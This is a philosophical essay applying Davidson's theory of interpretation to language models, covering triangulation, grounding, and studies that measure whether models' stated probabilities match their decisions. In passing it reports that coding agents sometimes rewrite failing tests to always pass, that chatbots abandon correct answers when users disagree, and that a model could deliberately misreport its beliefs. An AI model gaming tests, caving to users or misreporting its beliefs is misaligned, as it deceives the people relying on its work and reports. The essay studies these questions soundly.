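Davidson thought an interpreter had to compare a speaker's sentences with the speaker's surroundings, such as the weather. In the simplest cases, he held, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* gives the example of believing that there is a dog in front of you. This belief is about a dog partly because you tend to have it when a dog is there and lose it when the dog leaves. An interpreter therefore starts by assuming that if the same thing causes a belief in her and a belief in a speaker, they are the same belief. This is why, under the principle of charity, she treats the speaker as largely right about his surroundings.

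The interpreter then has to allow for speakers who are ignorant of something, make mistakes or repeat what others have told them. On a dark night, for example, someone who didn't know that dogs bark could hear barking and not realise that a dog was nearby. Davidson wrote in 1987 that we can learn to use the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. But he held that all thought and language must rest on some words and beliefs that we acquired from the things they are about, or nobody could find out what we meant.

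### What a typed conversation leaves out

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson says the prediction was probably right, but he is more interested in whether the test could show that a machine thinks.

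Davidson agrees with Turing that it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would change his mind about what people can be made of and still regard his friend as a person. He also simplifies Turing's test by removing the human competitor, because a machine might think without resembling a person. The interrogator only has to decide whether one hidden object is thinking.

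Suppose the object answers English questions in good English, and its answers are relevant and seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this could not be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought might be someone else's, since a person could be typing the replies. Even if the interrogator knows that nobody is, a programmer might have connected the words with things and then given the machine only rules for connecting words with each other. The replies would then have meaning, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them.

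To rule this out, the interrogator has to know how the object's words are connected with the world. Davidson says we can learn this about people either by seeing that someone is a person and inferring that he learned his language in the usual way, or by watching what he responds to when he speaks. Turing's test prevents the interrogator from doing either, and so does an ordinary chat window. Davidson therefore objects that the interrogator sees too little outward behaviour, whereas other critics often object that Turing looks only at outward behaviour.

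Davidson therefore changes the test again and brings the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things they can both sense. The object now needs senses, though they need not be like ours. Even this might not be enough, because someone could give a computer a camera and a program that makes it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson compares the computer to a speaker who learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which he calls "cogs". When this speaker first meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. The computer has no history with either animal, so Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the word.

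### Swampman and the need for a past

In the cogs example, what someone means depends on what happened to him earlier. Davidson's Swampman, an exact double of him that lightning creates by accident, is a more extreme case. Swampman moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson wrote in a 1987 essay, quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014), that his double can't recognise anything because "it never cognized anything in the first place". He compared having a thought to having sunburn. Skin in exactly the same condition as sunburned skin isn't sunburned unless the sun caused that condition.

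Swampman is awkward for interpretationists. Everyone who met him would attribute Davidson's beliefs to him, and those attributions would predict his behaviour as well as they predicted Davidson's. If he has no beliefs, being interpretable in this way isn't enough for having them, unless an interpreter also needs to know a creature's history. Davidson thinks an interpreter does need to know it. An interpreter can usually infer a person's history from a brief look, but she may have to watch a machine long enough to see some of its history herself. By the same reasoning, Swampman could come to have thoughts after a few weeks of talking to the neighbours, because he would then have a history with them.

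A language model has a history, because it acquired its dispositions from text that people wrote about dogs, the moon and nearly everything else. Davidson's requirement therefore counts against the model only if learning from text is the wrong kind of history. In another essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson says that an artefact could have thoughts if it could learn, and had learned, from causal interactions with the world.

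### Two jobs for a second creature

Davidson's later work adds another condition, which he calls triangulation. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes Davidson's definition of it as a "three-way relation among two speakers and a common world". Two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. Davidson took the name from surveying. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains that surveyors can work out an object's distance from the length of a baseline and the angle to the object at each end. With only one angle, they would know the object's direction but not its distance.

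Davidson uses triangulation partly to identify which of a thought's causes the thought is about. When a child sees a table and says "table", the causes of the word include the table, the light it reflects and the activity of the child's retinas. In *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, James traces Davidson's interest in this problem to a long debate with Quine, who linked sentences to the stimulation of the speaker's senses. Davidson linked them to the objects themselves, so he needed a reason to choose the table over the other causes.

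His essay "The Second Person" locates that reason in three patterns of similarity. The child finds tables similar, since she responds to them in similar ways. We also find tables similar, and we find her responses to them similar. If we trace the causes of her responses and ours back to where they meet, we arrive at the table. What happens in the child's eyes causes what she says but not what we say.

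This does more to settle how far away the cause is than what it includes. The lamp that lights the table is also a common cause of both responses, and the child could be responding to the table's surface or its shape. It is also unclear why a second creature is necessary, since the table is also a common cause of the very different stimulations a single child receives from seeing it, touching it and bumping into it in the dark.

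The other job is to account for the idea of being wrong. Davidson had already argued in "Rational Animals" that believers need this idea and get it from communication, and he returned to the point in "Three Varieties of Knowledge". Suppose two people at a bus stop both say "bus" whenever a bus turns the corner. One day only one of them says it. They look again and see a lorry. Because they usually agree, the disagreement gives them a reason to distinguish what one of them thought was coming from what was coming. Someone alone could be disappointed when no bus arrived, but Davidson doubted that this would be enough to give her the idea that she had been mistaken.

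Many critics object that triangulation presupposes the thought it is supposed to explain. Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether adding a second individual could help if we assume that a solitary one has no thoughts. Two birds might react to a hawk and to each other's alarm calls without thinking anything. We can identify the hawk as the common cause of their reactions, but we already have thoughts about hawks. If each bird understands that the other is reacting to the hawk, it already has such thoughts too, so triangulation can't explain how it got them.

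Davidson replied that he was not trying to build thought out of simpler ingredients. In his view, thought, speech and the idea of an objective world depend on each other, and none comes first. That is a reasonable position, since buyers and sellers also depend on each other and we don't have to explain which came first. But it means that we can't decide whether a machine thinks by checking off a list of simpler steps. It also leaves open whether a thinker must have triangulated or only needs to be able to. This hardly matters for people, because we have all triangulated since childhood, but a newly trained model might be able to triangulate without ever having done so.

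### An octopus on the line

In a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies by spotting patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself. At first A notices nothing. When she describes a coconut catapult she has made, the octopus can congratulate her as B would have. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

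As a prediction of what such systems could do, this has not held up. A current chatbot could give A sensible advice because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had listened to only two people. But an octopus that had listened to millions of people could save A's life without ever having encountered a bear.

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds the same worry in several other researchers. He reduces it to the premises that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. We can combine it with Davidson's conditions to get a fuller argument:

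1. A system has beliefs about the world only if some of its responses depend on things in the world.
2. They must depend on those things through the system's own senses, and not only through what other people have written.
3. A language model takes in only text.
4. A believer must also have triangulated, by responding to the same things as another creature and to that creature's responses.
5. A language model has never triangulated.

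Premises 1 to 3 together imply that language models have no beliefs about the world. Premises 4 and 5 imply that they have no beliefs at all.

### Thinking without senses

Premise 1 is plausible for beliefs about dogs, but it doesn't rule out beliefs about numbers. Davidson went further and said we have no reason to think the computer with the camera means anything at all. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects that missing causal connections rule out only particular thoughts, not thinking in general. He imagines a brain in a vat. It can't think about Socrates, because it has no causal link to him, but it could dream and do mathematics. It could even understand what a leg is, because a leg is anything that does a certain job for an animal.

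A Davidsonian could answer that you can't understand what legs do without knowing about animals and movement, and that some of this knowledge must come from dealing with things. Kuczynski finds this "highly dubious". He adds that if it were true, we should stop defining intelligence as an ability to see how propositions are related, since a double of Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. But a brain can be clever without having beliefs about anything in particular, so this last point doesn't help much in deciding what a language model believes.

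Chalmers describes a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images. He argues that it could judge that one plus one is two, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and wonder what causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp the concept of red, and it probably couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. He argues that such a being is possible because we can conceive of it and none of the theories he considers gives good reason to rule it out. On some of those theories, what we think depends partly on our surroundings. He replies that this is plausible for thoughts about water but not for every thought about the number two.

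Interpretationists have their own reason to be suspicious of the pure thinker. It has no inputs or outputs, so nobody could interpret it from its behavior, and Davidson held that what we could not interpret is not thought. But Chalmers also describes a "pure thinker/talker", which can understand and produce language but has no other senses. An interpreter could ask it for proofs, tell it about a mistake in one and see whether it corrected the others, all without pointing at any object. A language model's lack of senses therefore seems to matter very little for beliefs about arithmetic.

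### Contact through other people's words

Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker/talker could think about Obama after reading sentences about him. People wrote those sentences because of Obama, so they connect the reader to him. Most of us have a similar connection to him, since we have only read about him or seen him on a screen. What a thinker/talker refers to also depends on where its text came from. Chalmers borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a distant planet where the liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical make-up. If two identical thinker/talkers learned the word "water", one on each planet, each would refer to the liquid on its own planet.

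Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that several philosophers defend accounts of this kind, on which training on text can make a model part of the chain of people who pass on a name. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers, who know the bearer of a name and keep its use going, from consumers, who only pick the name up. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies this distinction to language models and concludes that they can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers. He thinks their output has meaning because it depends on a language that already exists, but he does not think this gives them minds.

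Another reply appeals to deference. You may not be able to tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still means elm when you say it, because you rely on people who can tell the difference. A model might rely on us in the same way. Davidson was not sympathetic to this idea, because he thought that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's other beliefs. He had once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Tyler Burge's view implied that when Davidson and a better-informed friend both said that Carl had arthritis, they expressed the same belief, but Davidson denied this. So an interpretationist who follows him can't assume that a model means what English speakers mean just because it learned from them. She has to look at what else it says about arthritis. In practice, this may make little difference, since current models can usually explain what arthritis is.

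These replies show that premise 2 is too strict for many beliefs. Historians have beliefs about Julius Caesar, though their only contact with him is through texts and artifacts. But historians have seen people, swords and rivers. Davidson allowed that we can learn some words at second hand only if we have learned others at first hand, and a model trained only on text seems to have learned all its words at second hand, except words about text itself. If you ask a model to shorten the third line of a poem, you and the model both have access to that line.

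The structure of a text may contain more information about the world than it first appears to. Søgaard describes how researchers matched the words of two languages without translations. This was possible because the lists of numbers that represent the words have a similar arrangement in both languages. So an interpreter with only text in an unknown language might make some progress by comparing its arrangement with that of a language she knew.

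Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related experiment with Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Training on moves alone had therefore given the model information about the state of the board.

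But different things can share the same arrangement. The same moves could describe a game with red and green counters, or one that existed only on paper. Similarly, in Davidson's "Rome" example, moving every city by the same amount leaves all the relations between them unchanged. Søgaard distinguishes between referring to a representation of the world and referring to the world itself, and claims that experiments support only the first. He thinks a full account of reference needs both structure and chains of communication, with structure mattering more for colour words and chains mattering more for names.

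A model's words might also be about a world of its own. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi suggests that a language model builds a self-contained world from the relations between words. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, rejects this with an argument from Davidson. If we couldn't translate anything a system produced, we would have no reason to call it language. We do understand most of what language models produce, and we can tell that a model has invented a book only if we take it to be talking about the same libraries and authors as we are. This is a good reason to reject the idea of a self-contained world, but it doesn't show that a model has beliefs about our world, a question Denson deliberately leaves aside.

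### Models that take in more than text

Premise 3 fairly described the models that Bender and Koller discussed, but leading models now accept images as well as text, and some accept sound. Chalmers separates three things that "sensing" might mean: receiving input from outside, having a certain kind of experience, and representing things in a picture-like way. Image files clearly provide input, but it is much less clear whether a model experiences anything when it processes them. The input matters most to Davidson's interpreter, because she needs to know what the model is responding to. She can photograph her kitchen and ask how many chairs there are, then remove one and send another photograph. If the answers change with the chairs, she has learned something that a text-only exchange could not have shown her.

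Davidson's computer with a camera could pass this test too, and he still denied that the computer meant anything. But he was imagining a machine whose responses came from a programmer. A model trained on photographs of dogs responds as it does partly because of dogs, since light from real dogs produced the photographs. The model learns the word "dog" from captions that people wrote, but children also learn the word from other people. And someone who has seen squid only in photographs can still have beliefs about squid.

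Adding images seems to improve a model's other abilities surprisingly little. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar results on law exams and other standardised tests. This suggests that a model can learn from text most of what those exams require. The results don't settle Davidson's question of what the words are connected to, because exams only measure how many answers are correct.

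A user who uploads a photograph of a kitchen chooses what the model sees, and the model can't walk around the room to look behind the door. An agent that can act and then observe the result has more control over what it observes, and is a better test of the last two premises.

### A failing test

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and receive the results. Suppose a programmer and a coding agent are working on a library's website. One test, which checks that a book borrowed today is not overdue, fails. The programmer thinks a change she made yesterday to the code for fines caused the failure. The agent suggests instead that the computer is set to the wrong time zone, so its clock already shows tomorrow's date. They correct the time zone, but the test still fails. The agent withdraws its suggestion, reads yesterday's change and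 finds a plus sign that should be a minus sign. They correct it, and the test passes.

Much of Davidson's triangle is present here. The programmer and the agent both respond to the failing test, though she receives it as light from a screen and the agent receives it as tokens. They also respond to each other. The agent proposes a different explanation because of what the programmer said, and she agrees to rerun the test because of its proposal. The result doesn't depend on what either of them expects, so it can be evidence that one of them is wrong.

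It is less certain that what the agent and the programmer share is the test. The nearest common cause of their responses is the message that the test printed, so the agent might be responding only to the message. Its next steps are some evidence against this, because it treats the message as a sign of a problem elsewhere and changes the clock and then the code. An agent responding only to the message could have rewritten the test so that it always reported success. Coding agents sometimes do this, and when they do, it is harder to say that they and the programmer were dealing with the same problem.

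We also need to know why the agent withdrew its suggestion. Chatbots often give way when a user disagrees, even when they are right. If the agent would have withdrawn its suggestion whatever the second run had shown, it was responding to the programmer and not to the test. An interpreter could find out by restoring the session to the moment before the second run and supplying a passing result instead. The agent should then conclude that the time zone was the problem, and stick to this even if the programmer goes on blaming her own code.

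Another doubt is whether the agent treats the programmer as someone with beliefs. In Davidson's account, speakers interpret each other rather than merely react to sounds. The agent could probably explain what the programmer had thought and why her guess was reasonable. But anyone who denies that its other sentences express beliefs will also deny that this explanation does, so the example can't convince them. It does answer Davidson's objection that Turing's interrogator could not see what the machine was responding to.

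The world they share is also small. It contains files, clocks and error messages, but no dogs or rain. Davidson thought that big differences in what two creatures could perceive would limit both communication and thought, and that having thoughts was probably a matter of degree. On that view, an interpreter could have good grounds for attributing beliefs about the test to the agent, but weaker grounds for beliefs about the library's carpets.

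### Correction in training and in conversation

The agent, like the programmer, already had the idea of being wrong when this session began. If Davidson is right that a thinker must acquire this idea by triangulating, we have to ask whether anything in the model's training could have served as triangulation. An obvious candidate is the stage of posttraining in which people rank its replies. Søgaard attributes a similar proposal to the philosopher Patrick Butlin and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that feedback from people can connect a chatbot's words to the world in a way that predicting text does not.

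Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that feedback left it unchanged. There would then be two identical models, and only the one that had received feedback would refer to anything. He considers this absurd, particularly since people constantly copy models. Davidson would not have found it absurd in itself, because he said the same about himself and Swampman. Copying isn't a serious problem for him either, because a copied model could inherit the original's history. It resembles the original because it was made from it, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence. But Davidson cared about the past because it explains how a speaker came to use words as he does, and feedback that changed nothing would explain very little about how a model uses words.

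Even when feedback changes a model, it has only part of the structure of triangulation. Developers often use the raters' choices to train a second network that scores replies, then train the model to get high scores. If the question is about the weather in Madrid, a rater may not know the weather there. She and the model share only the text of the replies. Correction also goes only from her to the model.

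Training on problems whose answers a program can check has almost the opposite shortcoming. If the model writes code that crashes, the crash happens whatever anyone thinks of the code. But a program checks the result, so there is no second creature whose response the model could compare with its own. This might be enough to connect the word "crash" with crashes, the first job Davidson gave to triangulation, but it does less for the second, because the model has nobody to disagree with.

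A conversation can present a model with both a person and an object. Although the model's weights stay fixed during the conversation, it can use corrections that remain in its context window, so fixed weights don't necessarily rule out the learning that Davidson required. Suppose a programmer working with an agent decides to call a recurring fault "the midnight bug". The agent uses the name correctly when the fault next appears, and points out when the programmer mistakes a different fault for it. Nobody had used the name for this fault before, so the agent must have learned to apply it from their work together.

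Some people with severe amnesia forget new events within minutes but can still talk to a doctor about the table between them. They can still triangulate because they learned about tables and other people long ago. A model in conversation might be in a similar position if its training gave it enough of a past. But comparing it to one patient is misleading in another way, because while the agent that learned about the midnight bug is using that name, the same model is running in thousands of other conversations where it has never come across the bug.

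## What choices add to speech, and whether models' choices fit their stated beliefs

A coding agent can tell a programmer that the computer's time zone is wrong, and it can also change it. An interpreter needs evidence from both speech and action, because what people say depends on their desires as well as their beliefs. A friend who calls your essay stunning may admire it or may only want to please you. Even a sincere speaker who says it will rain hasn't told you how sure he is.

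A single choice, like the cook's decision to add sage, depends on both belief and desire, so it can't show by itself what the speaker believes. But an interpreter can arrange several choices so that the desire stays the same while the event changes. Suppose the speaker would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads. The prize is the same, so if he wants the money, he presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads.

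### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey turned this idea into a method of measurement in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He wanted to measure credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone's bets depend on both how likely she thinks the events are and how much she values the prizes. We could infer either one from her bets if we knew the other, but at the start we know neither.

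Ramsey's solution was to look for an event that the agent treats as even odds. Suppose Ada prefers a concert ticket (A) to a pen (B), and doesn't care for its own sake how a coin lands. An interpreter offers her two gambles. One gives her the ticket for heads and the pen for tails, and the other gives her the pen for heads and the ticket for tails. If p is Ada's credence in heads, and U (for utility) is how much she values something, she will be indifferent between the gambles only if

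pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B) = pU(B) + (1 − p)U(A)

Ada doesn't value the ticket and the pen equally, so the two sides match only when p = 0.5. The interpreter now knows one of Ada's credences without knowing how much she values anything.

She can use the coin to build a scale. She sets U(A) = 1 and U(B) = 0, which is as arbitrary as calling the freezing point of water 0 degrees. Then she looks for something that Ada values as much as a gamble that gives her the ticket for heads and the pen for tails. If this is a paperback, the paperback is worth 0.5. Next she looks for something that Ada values as much as a gamble between the paperback and the pen. If this is a box of tea, the tea is worth 0.25.

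The scale lets her measure Ada's credence in other events. Suppose Ada is indifferent between the tea and a gamble that gives her the ticket if her sister's train is late and the pen if it isn't. Then

0.25 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0

and Ada's credence that the train will be late is 0.25. The interpreter can check this result. A gamble that gives Ada the ticket if the train is on time should be worth 0.75 to her, so she should prefer it to the paperback.

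This assumes that Ada's preferences stay the same while the interpreter questions her. Her preferences also have to be consistent, so if she prefers the ticket to the paperback and the paperback to the tea, she must prefer the ticket to the tea. And the value of a prize can't depend on the event. If Ada were going to the concert with her sister, a late train might spoil the evening. The ticket would then be worth less to her in the case where she won it, so the calculation would give the wrong credence.

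### Preferring one sentence to another

Ramsey's interpreter has to explain the gambles to Ada, so she must already understand Ada's language. Davidson's radical interpreter can't do this because she doesn't yet understand the speaker's language. In "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action" (1980), Davidson therefore started from a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true. An interpreter could discover that a German speaker would rather "Es regnet" were true than "Es schneit" without knowing what either sentence means. His preference depends on what the sentences mean, what he believes and what he wants, and she has to work out all three.

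To do this, Davidson adapted a decision theory that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had published in 1965. Jeffrey gave each proposition a desirability, D, which we can think of as how welcome the news would be that it was true. If X and Y can't both be true, then

D(X or Y) = [P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

where P is the agent's credence. Davidson applied this to sentences. The interpreter no longer has to offer anyone a gamble, because "X or Y" leaves open which of the two is true and so already works like one.

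The formula has a useful consequence for a sentence S and its negation. One of them has to be true, so "S or not S" is no news at all, and we can set its desirability at 0. This gives

P(S)D(S) + P(not S)D(not S) = 0

If S is good news, "not S" must be bad news, so an interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's word for "not" can look for an expression that turns sentences the speaker would welcome into sentences he wouldn't. Davidson looked for an expression meaning "not both", because logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it.

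Once the interpreter has desirabilities for S and its negation, the same equation gives her the speaker's credence in S. Suppose he has planned a picnic for tomorrow, and news that it will be sunny has a desirability of 1 for him, while news that it won't has a desirability of −3. His credence in sunshine must be 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. News of sunshine matters less to him than the opposite news would because he already expects sunshine.

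The interpreter still has to watch the weather to find out that the sentence is about sunshine. But she now knows how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, not only whether he would assent to it. She can see whether dark clouds make him less confident, and which sentences he treats as evidence for others. Some indeterminacy remains, because in Jeffrey's theory more than one set of credences and desirabilities often fits the same preferences.

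Davidson knew that people's preferences aren't perfectly stable. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), he describes an experiment in which people chose between every pair of options in a small set, and repeated this over several sessions. At first, some of them chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They received no rewards or feedback between sessions, but by the sixth session their choices were almost perfectly consistent. Making the choices had changed the preferences that Davidson was trying to measure.

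An interpreter of a language model can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other.

### Whether a model can act

One objection to using these methods on language models is that the models act very little. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that the models perform acts that mental states could explain. If a model produces only text, an interpreter who looks for its choices will apparently find only more speech.

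But people also act with words when they place orders, resign from jobs or sell shares. These are acts because something happens as a result. By this standard, a model that writes "Accept the bet" in reply to a questionnaire has hardly acted, since nobody will pay it or take anything from it. Economists have a similar worry about hypothetical questions, so they often pay people real money that depends on their choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to offer a model an incentive it has reason to find credible.

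Games provide somewhat better evidence, because a move changes what happens next. So do experiments in which a model chooses what to test and then receives the results. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best candidate among many combinations of features. A second model read their written reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each feature was to belong to the best candidate. These estimates correlated well with the candidates the models then chose.

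A coding agent that works on a task for several hours may delete files, send messages and spend its user's money, and each of these actions rules out something else it could have done. It also makes many connected choices, which give an interpreter more of the evidence that David Lewis wanted about Karl. The claim that models can't act was much more persuasive when they could only answer questions. But an agent usually gets its goals from its instructions, so its choices may show what it believes but not what it would want if nobody had told it what to do.

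### Whether its choices are stable

The other objection is that small changes of wording can change a model's behaviour. Keeling and Street give the example of "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The questions mean the same, but a model may give the possible answers different probabilities depending on which it is asked. If Ada preferred the ticket to the pen only when someone listed the ticket first, Ramsey's method would not produce a usable scale.

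Random sampling is another source of instability. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that it can make a model give incompatible answers to the same question, but this seems to happen less often than their argument suggests. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested models by repeatedly asking them the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models trained further on narrow tasks often did, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves.

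Repeating a question word for word doesn't test whether the answer changes with the wording. Some philosophers answer the objection about inconsistency by treating each conversation as a separate agent, whose answers needn't match those in other conversations. Alternatively, we can measure how much the wording affects the answers and see whether a stable belief could explain the pattern that remains.

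### Sixteen questions and one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took this approach. They asked models many different questions about the same uncertain fact and tried to explain all the answers with a single number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief that the fact is true.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

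- In the medical cases, a model read about a person in a US health survey and answered questions about whether the person had chronic kidney disease and needed screening.
- In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. It then answered questions about whether a particular player was a werewolf and whether to vote against that player.
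- In the scientific cases, it read a description of a social science experiment and answered questions about which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, with the answer to be given as a number in one, a choice between five ranges of probability in another, and a phrase such as "somewhat likely" in the third. Another prompt asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also asked for decisions but included a rule or payoffs. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four described how bad each kind of mistake would be.

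Smolin and Wilder matched these twelve prompts so that a rational agent would treat them alike. Suppose a bet pays r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than

t = 1/(r + 1)

The same threshold applies if missing a case of the disease is r times as bad as an unnecessary test. They set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A bet at 4 to 1, for example, should get the same answer as an instruction to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of the disease.

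For each decision prompt j, their formula for the probability that the model says yes is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model responds to that prompt, and together they set the threshold, the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. When βⱼ is high, the model's answers change sharply around the threshold. For instance, if the threshold is 0.2 and βⱼ is 2, the model will say yes about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and about 88 per cent of the time when z is 0.4. Smolin and Wilder required βⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They also assumed that the probabilities a model states vary randomly around z.

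They estimated these quantities from one group of cases and then ran tests on cases they had set aside. In one test, they worked out z for each new case from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. In another, they used the decisions to predict the answers about probability. The first test is close to what an interpreter does when she attributes a belief to someone because of what he says and then predicts what he will do.

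For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions followed the inferred belief only loosely. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one and allowing more complicated relationships between belief and action, but neither change improved the predictions.

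The formula might have predicted well only because it had been fitted to examples of every prompt. To check, they fitted a version of it to two of the three kinds of payoff prompt and used the threshold implied by the third to predict answers to it. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted behaviour in the third. The predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones.

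Weaker models often needed a higher probability of disease to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule about screening. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the ones in the prompts. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive accuracy that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers. It predicted what weaker models would do much less accurately.

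These results are good evidence against the claim that a model's answers are too unstable for an interpreter to use. But nearly all the decision prompts supplied the payoffs or a rule, so Smolin and Wilder, unlike Ramsey, did not have to work out what the models wanted. They tested whether the models had stable beliefs. Testing whether the models had stable desires of their own would need different experiments. Smolin and Wilder also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A model could therefore estimate a probability, compare it with the 20 per cent in the prompt and answer accordingly, which makes the agreement less surprising. Even so, its answers could agree only if it reached similar estimates each time.

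### Bets against their own forecasts

Other researchers have found much less agreement between models' stated beliefs and their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Then they gave the models a market's probabilities for the same events and asked them to bet.

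A model that thinks an event 70 per cent likely should bet on it if the market puts it at 50 per cent, but the models often bet against their own forecasts. No model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not in many of the tests. Most of the models could work out the right bet on a coin toss, so they didn't simply fail to understand betting. Their bets were also fairly consistent with each other, as they tended to choose the same side when the researchers changed how they should value their winnings.

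An interpreter might conclude that the bets expressed a belief that the forecasts did not. The market may also have changed the models' beliefs. Pal and colleagues told the models that the market was fair, and a forecaster who learns that a fair market disagrees with her has some reason to revise her forecast. But they also told the models to bet in line with their own beliefs, and moving closer to the market price would explain small bets better than bets on the opposite side.

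The researchers also challenged models' answers to test whether the models were more likely to defend those they were more confident in, which bears on whether chatbots give way too easily when users disagree with them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that greater confidence always went with more resistance, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 by one measure of confidence, so it was more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

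Yamin and colleagues used a test that requires no assumptions about a model's preferences. Suppose a model gives two patients each a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one of them. This could be chance, but if the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often than others it gave the same probability, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

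They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the test, so the stated probabilities never captured everything that influenced the decisions. But most of the gaps were small. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

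They also checked whether higher stated probabilities made the models more likely to choose options that suited a patient who was ill. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and the evidence was compatible with this in six more. Only Llama on the fever problem clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing these tests would show only that a rational agent who held the stated belief could have made the same choices. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might pass too.

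### Changing one's mind by the right amount

An interpreter also expects people to revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Bayes' theorem gives the standard rule. If D is that a patient has diabetes and E is a new piece of evidence, then

P(D | E) = P(E | D)P(D) / [P(E | D)P(D) + P(E | not D)P(not D)]

Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's medical record and measured the probability each model assigned to diabetes. Then they revealed the rest of the record and measured it again. They also asked the models how likely the new evidence would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been. Even the most consistent model typically missed that value by about 24 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the true diagnosis less well than the first.

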